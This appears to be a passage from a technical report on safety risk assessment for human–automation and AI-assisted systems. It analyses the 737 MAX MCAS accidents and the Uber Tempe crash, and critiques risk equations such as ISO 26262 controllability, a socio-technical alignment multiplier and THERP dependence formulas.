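In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots assessed the change in a simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard class should stay the same. The analysis therefore went through a second review without anyone adding the missing alerts.

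### What the three crews faced

Investigators had flight recorder data from three flights to compare with Boeing's assumptions. These were the two accident flights and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which a different crew had flown with the same sensor fault. On all three, the stick shaker activated and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | Crew's response | Outcome |
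|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Lion Air flight | About 20° | Countered several MCAS inputs, then switched off the stabiliser motor | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 inputs, but not the last few fully | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered two inputs, one only partly, then apparently switched off the motor and later restored it | Crashed |

All three crews did part of what Boeing expected. They noticed that the nose was dropping and used the trim switches to raise it, but none immediately carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure. Even the crew that landed safely countered several inputs before the captain switched the motor off. The captain then switched it back on, turned it off again and left it off. That crew also worked through separate checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes.

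According to the recorder, the Ethiopian crew seem to have switched off the motor fairly early, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorder showed brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the motor was on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in an NTSB statement that both crews had responded differently from what Boeing and the FAA expected. He also stressed that the investigators' report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The three flights in the table are too few to estimate how often crews fail, and investigators studied them because two ended in disaster. But the flights show that trained crews could respond differently to the same kind of fault, which a single assumed response could not represent.

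Preliminary findings by the House Transportation Committee (2020) describe errors at several stages of the MAX's development and certification, beyond the assumed pilot response. The NTSB does not attribute Boeing's assumptions about pilots to cost pressure. Its account makes the MAX a clearer example of an estimate that was wrong at approval than of Rasmussen's gradual drift.

### Recommendations to the FAA

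The NTSB (2019) sent seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Manufacturers of other large aircraft should do the same, and the FAA should inform foreign regulators. The FAA should also develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it should set standards for systems that help crews identify the most urgent action, and require aircraft to have such systems.

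As early as 2002, a joint FAA and industry study team found no way to evaluate the probability of human error in the operation of a particular design, and was dissatisfied with the existing qualitative methods. The NTSB thought better methods had probably become available by 2019, but found that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them.

On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an emergency change to the flight manual. The new text described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the stabiliser motor off for the rest of the flight. Crews now had better information, but they still had to identify the fault among the other alerts. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later. Boeing also developed a software update to add further protection to MCAS, so that safety would not depend only on a better response from the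 crew.

A better procedure might also not have been enough on other aircraft. Investigators of the 2009 Air France crash found that a succession of failure messages did not help the Airbus crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes. The NTSB considered this similar to what the MAX crews experienced, although the aircraft and fault differed.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system steered, accelerated and braked, while an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds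 from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", plans to steer around her | Looking down |
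| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the employee takes over | Begins to steer |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's staff knew that people did this. Training for the test drivers included jaywalking pedestrians, and drivers told investigators they routinely encountered them.

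The braking delay was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when a situation called for very hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the employee take over. It did not alert her when the wait began. At 43 miles an hour, a car covers about 19 metres in that second. After the wait, the system braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although harder braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

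Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which favours Volvo, but in a separate track test in the UK, the braking also either avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

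By disabling Volvo's system, Uber lost both an automatic brake and a warning that might have made a distracted employee look up. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for the alert in the real crash.

### One person instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made recording easier, and removed the second person. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to operate more test cars.

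This decision best fits Rasmussen's account. It had a clear benefit, and Uber had a plausible argument that the tablet made it safe. But the remaining employee now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or remind her to pay attention.

On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

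Uber could have seen this kind of behaviour on its in-car cameras, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 test drivers breaking the rule against phone use. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route in automated mode 73 times and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

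The company had no safety division, no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road testing, and no formal safety plan. Several of its decisions weakened a safeguard that someone else relied on.

| Decision | Reason, where known | Effect on another safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Discard earlier movements after a new classification | Not given | The system recognised the danger later, which left less time for anyone to act |
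| Wait one second before hard braking | To avoid false alarms | Preventing the collision depended on an employee who had received no alert |
| Disable Volvo's warning and braking | Radar interference and conflicting commands | A distracted employee had neither an early warning nor an automatic backup |
| Remove the second employee | To operate more cars | The driver had more to do and nobody to correct her |
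| Check videos rarely | Not given | Phone use could continue unnoticed |

An illustrative calculation shows how these choices combine. It covers only the hazards that Uber's system fails to handle. An attentive employee is assumed to miss 10% of these hazards and a distracted one 34%, the share of time this employee looked down. Volvo's system fails to prevent 3 collisions in 20, or 15%.

| Employee | Volvo system on | Volvo system off |
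|---|---|---|
| Attentive (0.10) | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Distracted (0.34) | 0.051 | 0.34 |

Distraction adds 3.6 collisions per hundred such hazards with the Volvo system on and 24 with it off. A manager deciding how often to check the videos therefore could not judge the danger of a few distracted drivers without knowing whether the engineers had left the system on.

The figures are too crude to estimate Uber's actual risk. Somebody who glances down may look up in time, and somebody who watches the road can still miss a pedestrian. Volvo's 20 simulations are variations of one crash, so they provide little evidence about other hazards. The calculation also assumes that the employee's misses and Volvo's are independent, which they might not be if, for example, the road were very dark.

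### Who or what caused the crash

The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was the employee's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against *automation complacency*. Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means paying too little attention to an automated system because it usually works. The investigators also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who had crossed away from a crosswalk and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

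It is reasonable to hold the employee responsible for misconduct, because she had completed at least three weeks of training, knew the rule about phones and broke it for most of the journey. The company's decisions still matter for a risk estimate, which depends on how often somebody in that seat will stop watching. The company had reasons to expect that this would happen. It had already caught 18 people using phones, and the NTSB cites consistent research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, particularly when failures are rare.

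*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) uses the Uber crash to develop a broader framework. It divides the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and fail to know) and cultural. The system's loss of the pedestrian's earlier movements would count as technological, and the removal of the second employee as organisational. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) applies the framework to AI in healthcare and adds ways for organisations to counter such risks. The framework is qualitative. It can help an analyst look for sources of risk in more places, but an event tree would still need a figure for how much each factor changes the employee's miss rate.

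### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018. The NTSB describes changes to nearly every safeguard. Engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would control the brakes, so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. They also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep a record of an object's movements when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

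The company put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also created a safety department separate from the development team. The chime resembles Rasmussen's recommendation to make the limit of safe behaviour visible to the people approaching it. He is sceptical of simply widening the safety margin, because people tend to adapt and use it up.

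Uber reported that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms, but by then its cars were limited to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. The report therefore does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 miles an hour on ordinary roads, where Uber had tested before.

The NTSB also wanted regulators to check such arrangements before testing began. It recommended that companies submit safety assessments to the federal road safety agency and that Arizona require a plan for managing inattentive drivers. When Uber tested in Tempe, the state required no application for tests with a person in the car.

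### Reasoning from accidents chosen in hindsight

Investigators of both accidents had access to recorders, company documents and staff, so they could show which assumption failed and, for the Uber car, time each safeguard's failure to within a fraction of a second. Their findings are strong evidence that a decision in one part of an organisation can change how well a safeguard works in another.

It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. People study these accidents because they ended in deaths. Other companies may have disabled a backup system or reduced a crew without any harm, and nobody would have investigated those decisions in the same detail. Knowing the outcome also makes the decisions look worse than they did at the time. A car that brakes sharply for imaginary obstacles can also cause crashes, so the one-second delay was easier to defend before Tempe than after it. In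 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

The cases also provide different evidence about the risk equation. Boeing's formal safety assessment omitted the interaction between the alerts and the pilots. An analyst could have represented this interaction in an ordinary scenario, so the case supports those who blame the model rather than the definition of risk. At Uber, investigators found a lack of risk assessment mechanisms, so the crash is not evidence that a risk calculation left something out. It does show what a calculation would have needed to include.

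### Checking a prediction against experience

Comparing predicted with observed accident rates would avoid the problem of choosing cases in hindsight, but serious accidents are usually too rare for a single site to do this. The gas terminal's original estimate was 0.0001 accidents a year, and the estimate with dependent errors was 0.00098, about ten times higher. The chance of ten years without an accident is 99.9% under the first estimate and 99.0% under the second, so ten years of records would probably not show which is right.

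Rasmussen notes that engineers guarding against very rare accidents rely on being able to verify each safeguard separately during operation. The terminal's automatic shutdown should be needed once in 100 years if misses are independent, but about once in 10 years if they are dependent. Over 30 years, the chance that it is needed at least once is 26% with independent misses and 95% with dependent ones. Ten similar terminals could together collect 30 years of operating experience in three years, provided that they recorded every demand on the shutdown and shared the results.

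This check would miss a shutdown that fails more often because it shares a sensor with the AI, so engineers would have to test for that separately. The check also takes so long that conditions could change while the data come in.

Companies can sometimes observe a human safeguard more directly. Uber already had a camera pointed at each driver. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from the driver's last trip would have had about a 98% chance of seeing her looking down at least once.

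## Adding a term for interaction to the risk equation

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS activation, but nobody there had to estimate how likely that was. Carmakers have to rate the chance that people can still prevent harm after something fails, because ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, includes a term for it. Engineers in other fields add terms for workers or bystanders, and Flehmig and colleagues have proposed one for AI-assisted systems.

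### Controllability in cars

An assessor using ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. *Controllability* runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. "QM", for quality management, means that the hazard needs no ASIL. For S3 hazards the levels are:

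| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

In the full table, the level is D if the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability add up to 10, C if they add up to 9, B for 8, A for 7, and QM for anything lower. Adding class numbers is like multiplying the quantities behind them, as in the maritime risk matrix, so controllability acts as a multiplier on the risk. The assessor chooses the controllability class separately for each hazard and driving situation.

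*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) explains that the standard treats controllability as the estimated probability that the driver, or anyone else at risk, gains enough control to avoid the harm. Controllability is therefore a coarse version of 1 − m, where m is the operator's failure rate when the technology is wrong.

The rating made a large difference in a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Analysts assessed a generic lane-keeping system in cars that steer and control their own speed but need the driver to watch the road. They identified five hazards, such as steering too little or disengaging unexpectedly. When they assumed that the design kept the driver engaged, they assigned level B to four of the hazards and level D to one, steering too much. When they assumed that the driver might have stopped watching, they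 assigned level D to all five, although the possible faults were the same.

The analysts had good reasons to consider an inattentive driver. They cited reports of people misusing such systems, and a study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert. In other studies, drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 280 metres in 10 seconds.

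The automation works well enough for the driver to stop watching, which makes its faults more dangerous. The first gas-terminal tree left out this kind of interaction. The vehicle analysts had to think of it themselves because they found no clear guidance in the standard on rating controllability for automated vehicles.

The same term can also make a hazard look harmless. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to follow the car ahead and may fail to slow down on a tightly curved exit ramp. The crash could be fatal (S3), and the situation is fairly uncommon (E2). The standard's examples rate the loss of a driver-assistance system as C0 or C1, so the hazard drops to QM. Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported that rating, and pointed to problems in aviation when pilots and automation share control. The final level might still be higher,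 because the standard requires assessors to use the worst driving situation.

Reliable ratings would need tests with a representative sample of drivers and the actual interface. Manufacturers assign ASILs early in development, usually before they have settled those details. Van Eikema Hommes considers it most conservative to use severity alone when there are no valid data. Both US studies used the edition before ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), and ISO has since listed the 2018 edition for revision.

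### Avoidance, exposure and vulnerability

Machinery safety has a comparable term, the possibility of avoiding harm. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related controls on machines, an assessor considers how serious an injury would be, how often workers are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid harm. A worker might be able to step away from a slow conveyor but not from a fast press. If avoidance is "scarcely possible", the required performance of the safety function goes up one level on a five-level scale. At the gas terminal, the avoidance term would describe whether staff near the leak can get away, but not whether the operator in the control room closes the valve.

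The extra terms in Hendrycks's textbook also concern the people who might get hurt:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum covers every hazardous event h. For a slippery floor, exposure depends on how many people walk across it, and vulnerability depends on factors such as the bone density of those who fall. A common extension divides the result by people's ability to cope afterwards, for example with good medical care. The textbook comes closest to discussing the relationship between operators and AI when it suggests that people could reduce their vulnerability by relying less on AI.

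*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives an earlier version of the equation, hazard × exposure × vulnerability, and calls it "notional". The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Interaction here means only that the factors combine in some way to produce the risk. The textbook's equation is similarly loose. It shows that raising any factor raises the risk and that reducing one to zero removes it.

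A scheme quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores hazards from 1 to 64 with a different third term:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Hazards score low if they are easy to detect and develop gradually, and high if they strike at random because of hidden faults. A slow seep at the terminal would get a bad score for detectability, but that score would be the same for an alert operator and a complacent one because it rates the hazard.

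Controllability is the closest of these terms to what an analyst of an AI-assisted system needs, because it covers the response of the person in charge. However, it does not account separately for the organisation, whose training and staffing affect that response.

### Socio-technical alignment

Flehmig and colleagues want a single variable that covers the operator, the AI and the organisation together. They call it *socio-technical alignment* (STA) and put it in front of the set of risk triplets:

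R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2, and despite its name, a higher value means poorer alignment. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. A value below 1 means that the operator, the AI and the organisation work together well enough to reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit between them increases it.

The variable has a technical, a human and an organisational part. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so assessors would score each part using *proxies*, features they can observe. The hydrogen case study suggests some candidates. For the technical part, assessors could consider how well the system explains itself to its users. For the human part, they could compare the operators' competence with the difficulty of their task. For the organisational part, they could check whether procedures and training have kept up with the equipment. Flehmig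 and colleagues kept the variable simple so that people could use it, and left developing proper measures to later work.

### The hydrogen case

The case study concerns *bunkering* (refuelling ships) with liquid hydrogen. An emergency shutdown starts automatically once escaping gas reaches a flammable concentration. The AI's 200-second warning gives the operators a chance to use other safeguards first and finish refuelling without a shutdown.

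The event tree starts with escaping hydrogen and has five possible endings.

| AI | Operators | Emergency shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the danger | Respond successfully | Not needed | Refuelling completed |
| Predicts the danger | Fail to respond | Works | Safe shutdown |
| Predicts the danger | Fail to respond | Fails | Accident |
| Misses the danger | No branch | Works | Safe shutdown |
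| Misses the danger | No branch | Fails | Accident |

The tree has no branch for operators who notice a leak that the AI has missed. This is equivalent to setting m to 1 in the joint error formula, as if the operators relied on the AI completely. That assumption is pessimistic if they have other instruments to check. Under it, the outcome after an AI miss depends entirely on the shutdown.

Flehmig and colleagues compare two designs. The naive one has a voting mechanism as its only special safeguard, and the safeguarded one adds the AI monitor and the input check. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) outline the concept behind these additions in *AI and Functional safety*, a presentation for safety engineers. The monitor checks the AI's inputs and outputs for unusual data and for changes since training, such as a new camera with a different resolution. It calculates an index of how far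 the AI has deteriorated and reports to a supervisor. ISO/IEC's report on AI allows the supervisor to be a person or software, but Myklebust and colleagues recommend a person, in order to build trust in the system.

The additional equipment therefore gives somebody more to interpret. A supervisor who is also the control-room operator could receive a warning from the AI and a message from the monitor that the AI has become unreliable, and have 200 seconds to decide which to believe. Flehmig and colleagues expect alignment to worsen if the monitor is poorly explained, the harder task exceeds the operators' competence, or nobody updates the procedures for such conflicts.

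An invented example shows how this could raise the risk. Suppose the AI in the naive design misses 5% of dangerous leaks, and the operators fail to act on 2% of its correct predictions. The safeguards reduce the AI's misses to 3%. The probability that a leak leads to a demand on the shutdown is then:

Naive design: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

Safeguarded design, operators unaffected: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.049

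Safeguarded design, operators confused: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.079

With these figures, the safeguarded design is worse if the operators fail on more than about 4% of correct predictions, which is twice the previous rate. The calculation needs only a revised failure rate for the operators, not an STA variable.

Flehmig and colleagues compare the two designs only qualitatively. They assign no STA value to either design and conclude that risk could rise or fall. They introduce the case as a validation of the variable, but later acknowledge that formal validation would require more rigorous, empirical testing.

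In the invented example, the safeguarded design would look more dangerous than the naive design only if its STA were at least 1.4 times as high. The proposal gives an assessor no way to decide whether a badly explained monitor should have an STA of 1.1 or 1.6.

### Multiplying a list by a number

The formula also needs a rule that specifies which entries in the set of triplets to multiply. The set is a list, and multiplying a list by 1.5 has no meaning without such a rule.

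The imaginary fuel depot was expected to have an explosion that injured 1,000 people once in 10,000 years. If the STA is 2, doubling the frequencies gives the same explosion once in 5,000 years, while doubling the consequences gives an explosion that injures 2,000 people once in 10,000 years. Either way, the depot's expected harm rises from 0.3 to 0.6 injuries a year, but the risk curves differ, and Kaplan and Garrick treated the curve as the risk.

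Flehmig and colleagues write, in the same words as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, that their multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. That would be reasonable if STA were only a reminder, but it is hard to reconcile with giving STA a numerical range in which 1 means no change. The most natural reading is that STA multiplies each frequency, because poor alignment mainly makes accidents more likely. Even then, the multiplication fails if fᵢ is a probability above 0.5, since doubling it would give more than 1.

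The proposal also leaves open how to combine the three parts. For example, an assessor who scores each part on the same scale as the whole might give a terminal's technology 0.8, its operators 1.0 and the organisation 1.8.

| Rule | STA |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 |
| Product | 1.44 |
| Highest value | 1.8 |

The rule for combining the three scores determines whether the risk rises by 20% or by 80%. A product can also exceed the limit of 2, since three scores of 1.5 multiply to about 3.4. An average stays within the limit, but lets good technology compensate for a bad organisation. It also leaves out any interaction between the three parts, even though the variable is meant to represent interaction. A lack of training would add the same amount whether the AI is easy to understand or opaque. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how to weight the parts.

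### Counting the operator twice

An event tree for an AI-assisted system already includes a failure rate for the operator. If that rate reflects his training and his habit of relying on the AI, an assessor who raises STA for the same reasons counts them twice. At the gas terminal, the estimate with dependent errors was 0.00098 accidents a year, which already assumes that the operator misses 60% of the releases that the AI misses. Multiplying it by an STA of 1.5 because he is complacent would count the same effect again and give 0.00147.

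One company in the British depot review made the same mistake with its multiplier for staff training. Human reliability analysis methods also use multipliers, but apply them to an error probability for defined standard conditions. STA would need a similar baseline that clearly describes the operator, AI and organisation for which STA equals 1.

The range of STA is also a problem. Terrible teamwork can at most double the risk, but good teamwork can reduce it by any factor, since values such as 0.1 or 0.01 are allowed. A company that wanted a favourable result could therefore claim a large reduction in risk for good teamwork.

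### One number for every scenario

A single STA applies to the whole set of triplets, so it changes every scenario in the same proportion. It can change which of two designs looks safer, as Flehmig and colleagues intend, but it cannot change how the scenarios rank within one design.

Suppose lightning also causes a fire at the gas terminal 0.0003 times a year, and each fire does as much harm as a gas accident. The tree with independent misses puts gas accidents at 0.0001 a year, so lightning appears to be three times the risk. An STA of 2 doubles both figures, to 0.0006 for lightning and 0.0002 for gas, and lightning still ranks first. With dependent errors, however, gas accidents happen 0.00098 times a year, while lightning fires stay at 0.0003 because they don't depend on how closely the operator watches the gauges. A company that relied on STA would improve its lightning protection when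 it should be training its operator.

A separate STA for each scenario would solve this, much as assessors choose controllability separately for each hazard. But a multiplier for one scenario is a correction to that scenario's frequency. An analyst who knew the multiplier's value could correct the operator's failure rate directly and have a record of the change.

The upper limit on STA can also be too low. Even the highest possible STA raises the estimate that assumes independent errors only from 0.0001 to 0.0002 accidents a year, about a fifth of the estimate with dependent errors. Raising the limit would not be enough, because the right value depends on the calculation the analyst starts from.

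| Starting calculation | Accidents per year | STA needed to reach 0.00098 | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree, independent misses | 0.0001 | 9.8 | No |
| Two LOPA layers | 0.0002 | 4.9 | No |
| Event tree, dependent errors | 0.00098 | 1 | Yes |
| One LOPA layer | 0.002 | 0.49 | Yes |

The STA needed varies by a factor of 20 between rows, even though the operator, the AI and the company are the same in every row. The STA therefore measures how far the original calculation was wrong, not how well the three fit together. An assessor who inspected the control room but did not study the calculation could not work out the STA needed.

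### The case for an explicit term

Flehmig and colleagues could accept much of this and still defend the variable. Their main argument is the practical one that analysts may neglect what the equation does not show. An explicit term would make analysts consider how the operators, the AI and the organisation fit together, and might lead them to improve the design. An analyst who leaves STA out in effect sets it to 1, usually without having thought about it.

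The depot studies and the Boeing assessment show that analysts overlook interactions between people, technology and organisations. The lane-centring study offers some support for adding a term for interaction to the risk equation. Its analysts had to enter a controllability class, so they had to decide whether the driver was paying attention, and their decision moved four hazards up by two levels.

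In the cruise-control example, however, the same term led to a low rating with no clear evidence behind it, which made a potentially fatal hazard look minor. An STA score could have the same effect, particularly if a company scores its own organisation. A compulsory question about each assumption would direct attention to the same issues without producing a number that people might trust too much. But the question would be easier to ignore, because the calculation could go ahead without an answer.

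### What validation would require

Flehmig and colleagues say the main task for future work is to develop and validate proxies. They expect it to be difficult to find relevant data and people with enough expertise to judge them.

Engineers could test STA in several control rooms that have the same AI but differ in training, staffing and procedures. Assessors would independently score each room, and engineers would run simulated gas releases and count how often the operator and the AI together failed to stop them. If STA works, different assessors should give the same room similar scores, and a room with an STA of 1.6 should fail about twice as often as one with 0.8.

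The engineers would need about 430 simulated releases in each of the two rooms to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the same few operators handled all the releases, because results from the same person tend to be similar. They would also have to spread the releases out so that the operators didn't come to expect them.

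If the trial included enough AI misses, it could also measure m and i for each room, and the engineers could put those figures straight into an event tree. A validated STA would be most useful to other sites that could not afford such a trial, because they could score their own training and procedures instead.

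## Modelling people and organisations inside the probabilities

An analyst who keeps the risk equation unchanged has to include interaction in the probabilities. This is the usual view in probabilistic risk assessment. Paté-Cornell treats dependence as a reason to calculate risk, because analysts who only describe risks in words generally leave dependence out and may greatly underestimate the chance of failure. In her account, the multiplication rule already covers dependence through the factor p(B given A), though someone still has to supply that factor.

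When B is a human error, specialists in *human reliability analysis* (HRA) estimate its probability. Simon French, of Manchester Business School, dates the field to the 1960s, when analysts treated a person like any other component that might fail. The best-known later method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

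### One reading error, step by step

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion to the handbook, works through the response to a small leak of reactor coolant. The analyst visits the plant, talks the operators through the written procedure and then does a task analysis, breaking the procedure into separate actions such as reading the reactor's pressure from a chart recorder.

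The handbook gives a *base error probability* of 0.006 for a misreading of this kind. It applies to experienced staff under normal conditions, so the analyst adjusts it for *performance shaping factors*, such as stress, poor instructions or protective clothing. Bell and Swain assume moderately high stress. They double the base value for simple steps, such as turning a switch, but multiply it by five for tasks that require continuous monitoring, such as this one.

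The last adjustment is for dependence. A second operator might notice the mistake, but he spends most of his time on the telephone, guiding a colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain judge that he would catch about half the errors.

| Step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base error probability | From the handbook | 0.006 |
| Adjusted for stress | 0.006 × 5 | 0.03 |
| Second operator misses the error | (1 + 0.03) ÷ 2 | 0.515 |
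| Error happens and nobody catches it | 0.03 × 0.515 | 0.015 |

If the second operator had checked independently, with the same 0.03 chance of error, the result would have been 0.0009, about seventeen times lower.

Bell and Swain combine the errors that matter, allow for an alarm that could remind the operators of a forgotten step, and calculate a 7.3% chance that human error in the control room makes the response fail. A digital pressure display and a clearer graph would reduce it to 4.2%. The method can therefore compare two designs by their effect on operators, which Flehmig and colleagues wanted their socio-technical multiplier to do.

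The handbook covers the organisation mostly through assumptions. Its values apply to plants whose administrative control is about average for the industry and whose staff have spent at least six months in their jobs. Bell and Swain admit that there are no firm guidelines for deciding whether a plant is average, and leave the decision to analysts who have seen several plants.

A later and simpler method, SPAR-H, follows a similar sequence. NRC guidance tells its users to classify the task as diagnosis or action, rate the performance shaping factors, calculate the adjusted probability, account for dependence and check the result against a minimum. SPAR-H also deals with a problem that the socio-technical multiplier leaves open, which is that multiplying can push a probability above 1. When several conditions are bad, analysts replace the simple product with

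adjusted probability = k × M ÷ (k × (M − 1) + 1)

where k is the base error probability and M is all the multipliers combined. With k = 0.01 and M = 200, the simple product is 2, which is impossible. The formula gives 0.67.

### Five levels of dependence

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula for the probability that somebody fails at a task after failing at the one before. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the handbook's formulas and show that all five are versions of one expression:

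p(second failure given first failure) = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the probability of the second failure if the tasks were independent, and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Yang and Park use a different letter for d. The value of d is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

The table applies the formulas to the gas-terminal operator, who misses 10% of releases without AI. The last column uses each result as m, his miss rate when the AI is silent, and assumes that he obeys every warning.

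| Dependence | THERP formula | Result for k = 0.10 | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.000145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.000229 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.00055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The dependence formulas matter most when the base probabilities are small. The NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook gives the example of three tasks with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the tasks were independent, a person would fail at all three about 1.5 times in 100 million. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the figure is about 2.7 in 100,000, nearly 1,800 times higher.

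Analysts use judgement to choose the level of dependence. The draft advises them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place or serve the same function, or when the people doing them have similar training and status. An analyst who cannot decide between two levels should use the higher one.

### From two people to a person and an AI

Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for successive human actions, such as two steps by one operator or one person checking another's work. Applying them to an AI and an operator is an extrapolation, and the advice about training and status has no obvious equivalent for software. The formulas also cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely, so they would not suit an AI that is especially good at the cases people find hard.

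The analyst would also need different levels of dependence for the AI's successes and its failures, which Bell and Swain allow. An operator who obeys every warning depends completely on the AI when it correctly warns of a release, but he may still find the release himself if the AI misses it.

The experiments on AI advice provide a rough check. Rearranging the expression gives d = (m − k) ÷ (1 − k). In the Nottingham mammography pilot, readers missed 29% of the selected cancers when working alone and 61% when using the AI, so d is about 0.45, close to THERP's high level. In the tissue-sample experiment, errors rose from 7% to 22%, so d is 0.16. For the doctors in the colorectal study, d is 0.19. These last two values are near THERP's moderate level of 0.14.

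THERP's range of levels therefore looks reasonable for AI advice, but an analyst could not have used the method to predict that the mammogram readers needed a higher level than the others. These three values measure only the influence of the advice, because each compares performance on cases that the AI got wrong. At the terminal, however, an analyst would normally start from the operator's average miss rate of 0.10. If slow seeps are hard for both him and the AI, m is 0.37 even when he ignores the AI's silence. The formula would then give a d of 0.30, although the AI has not affected his behaviour.

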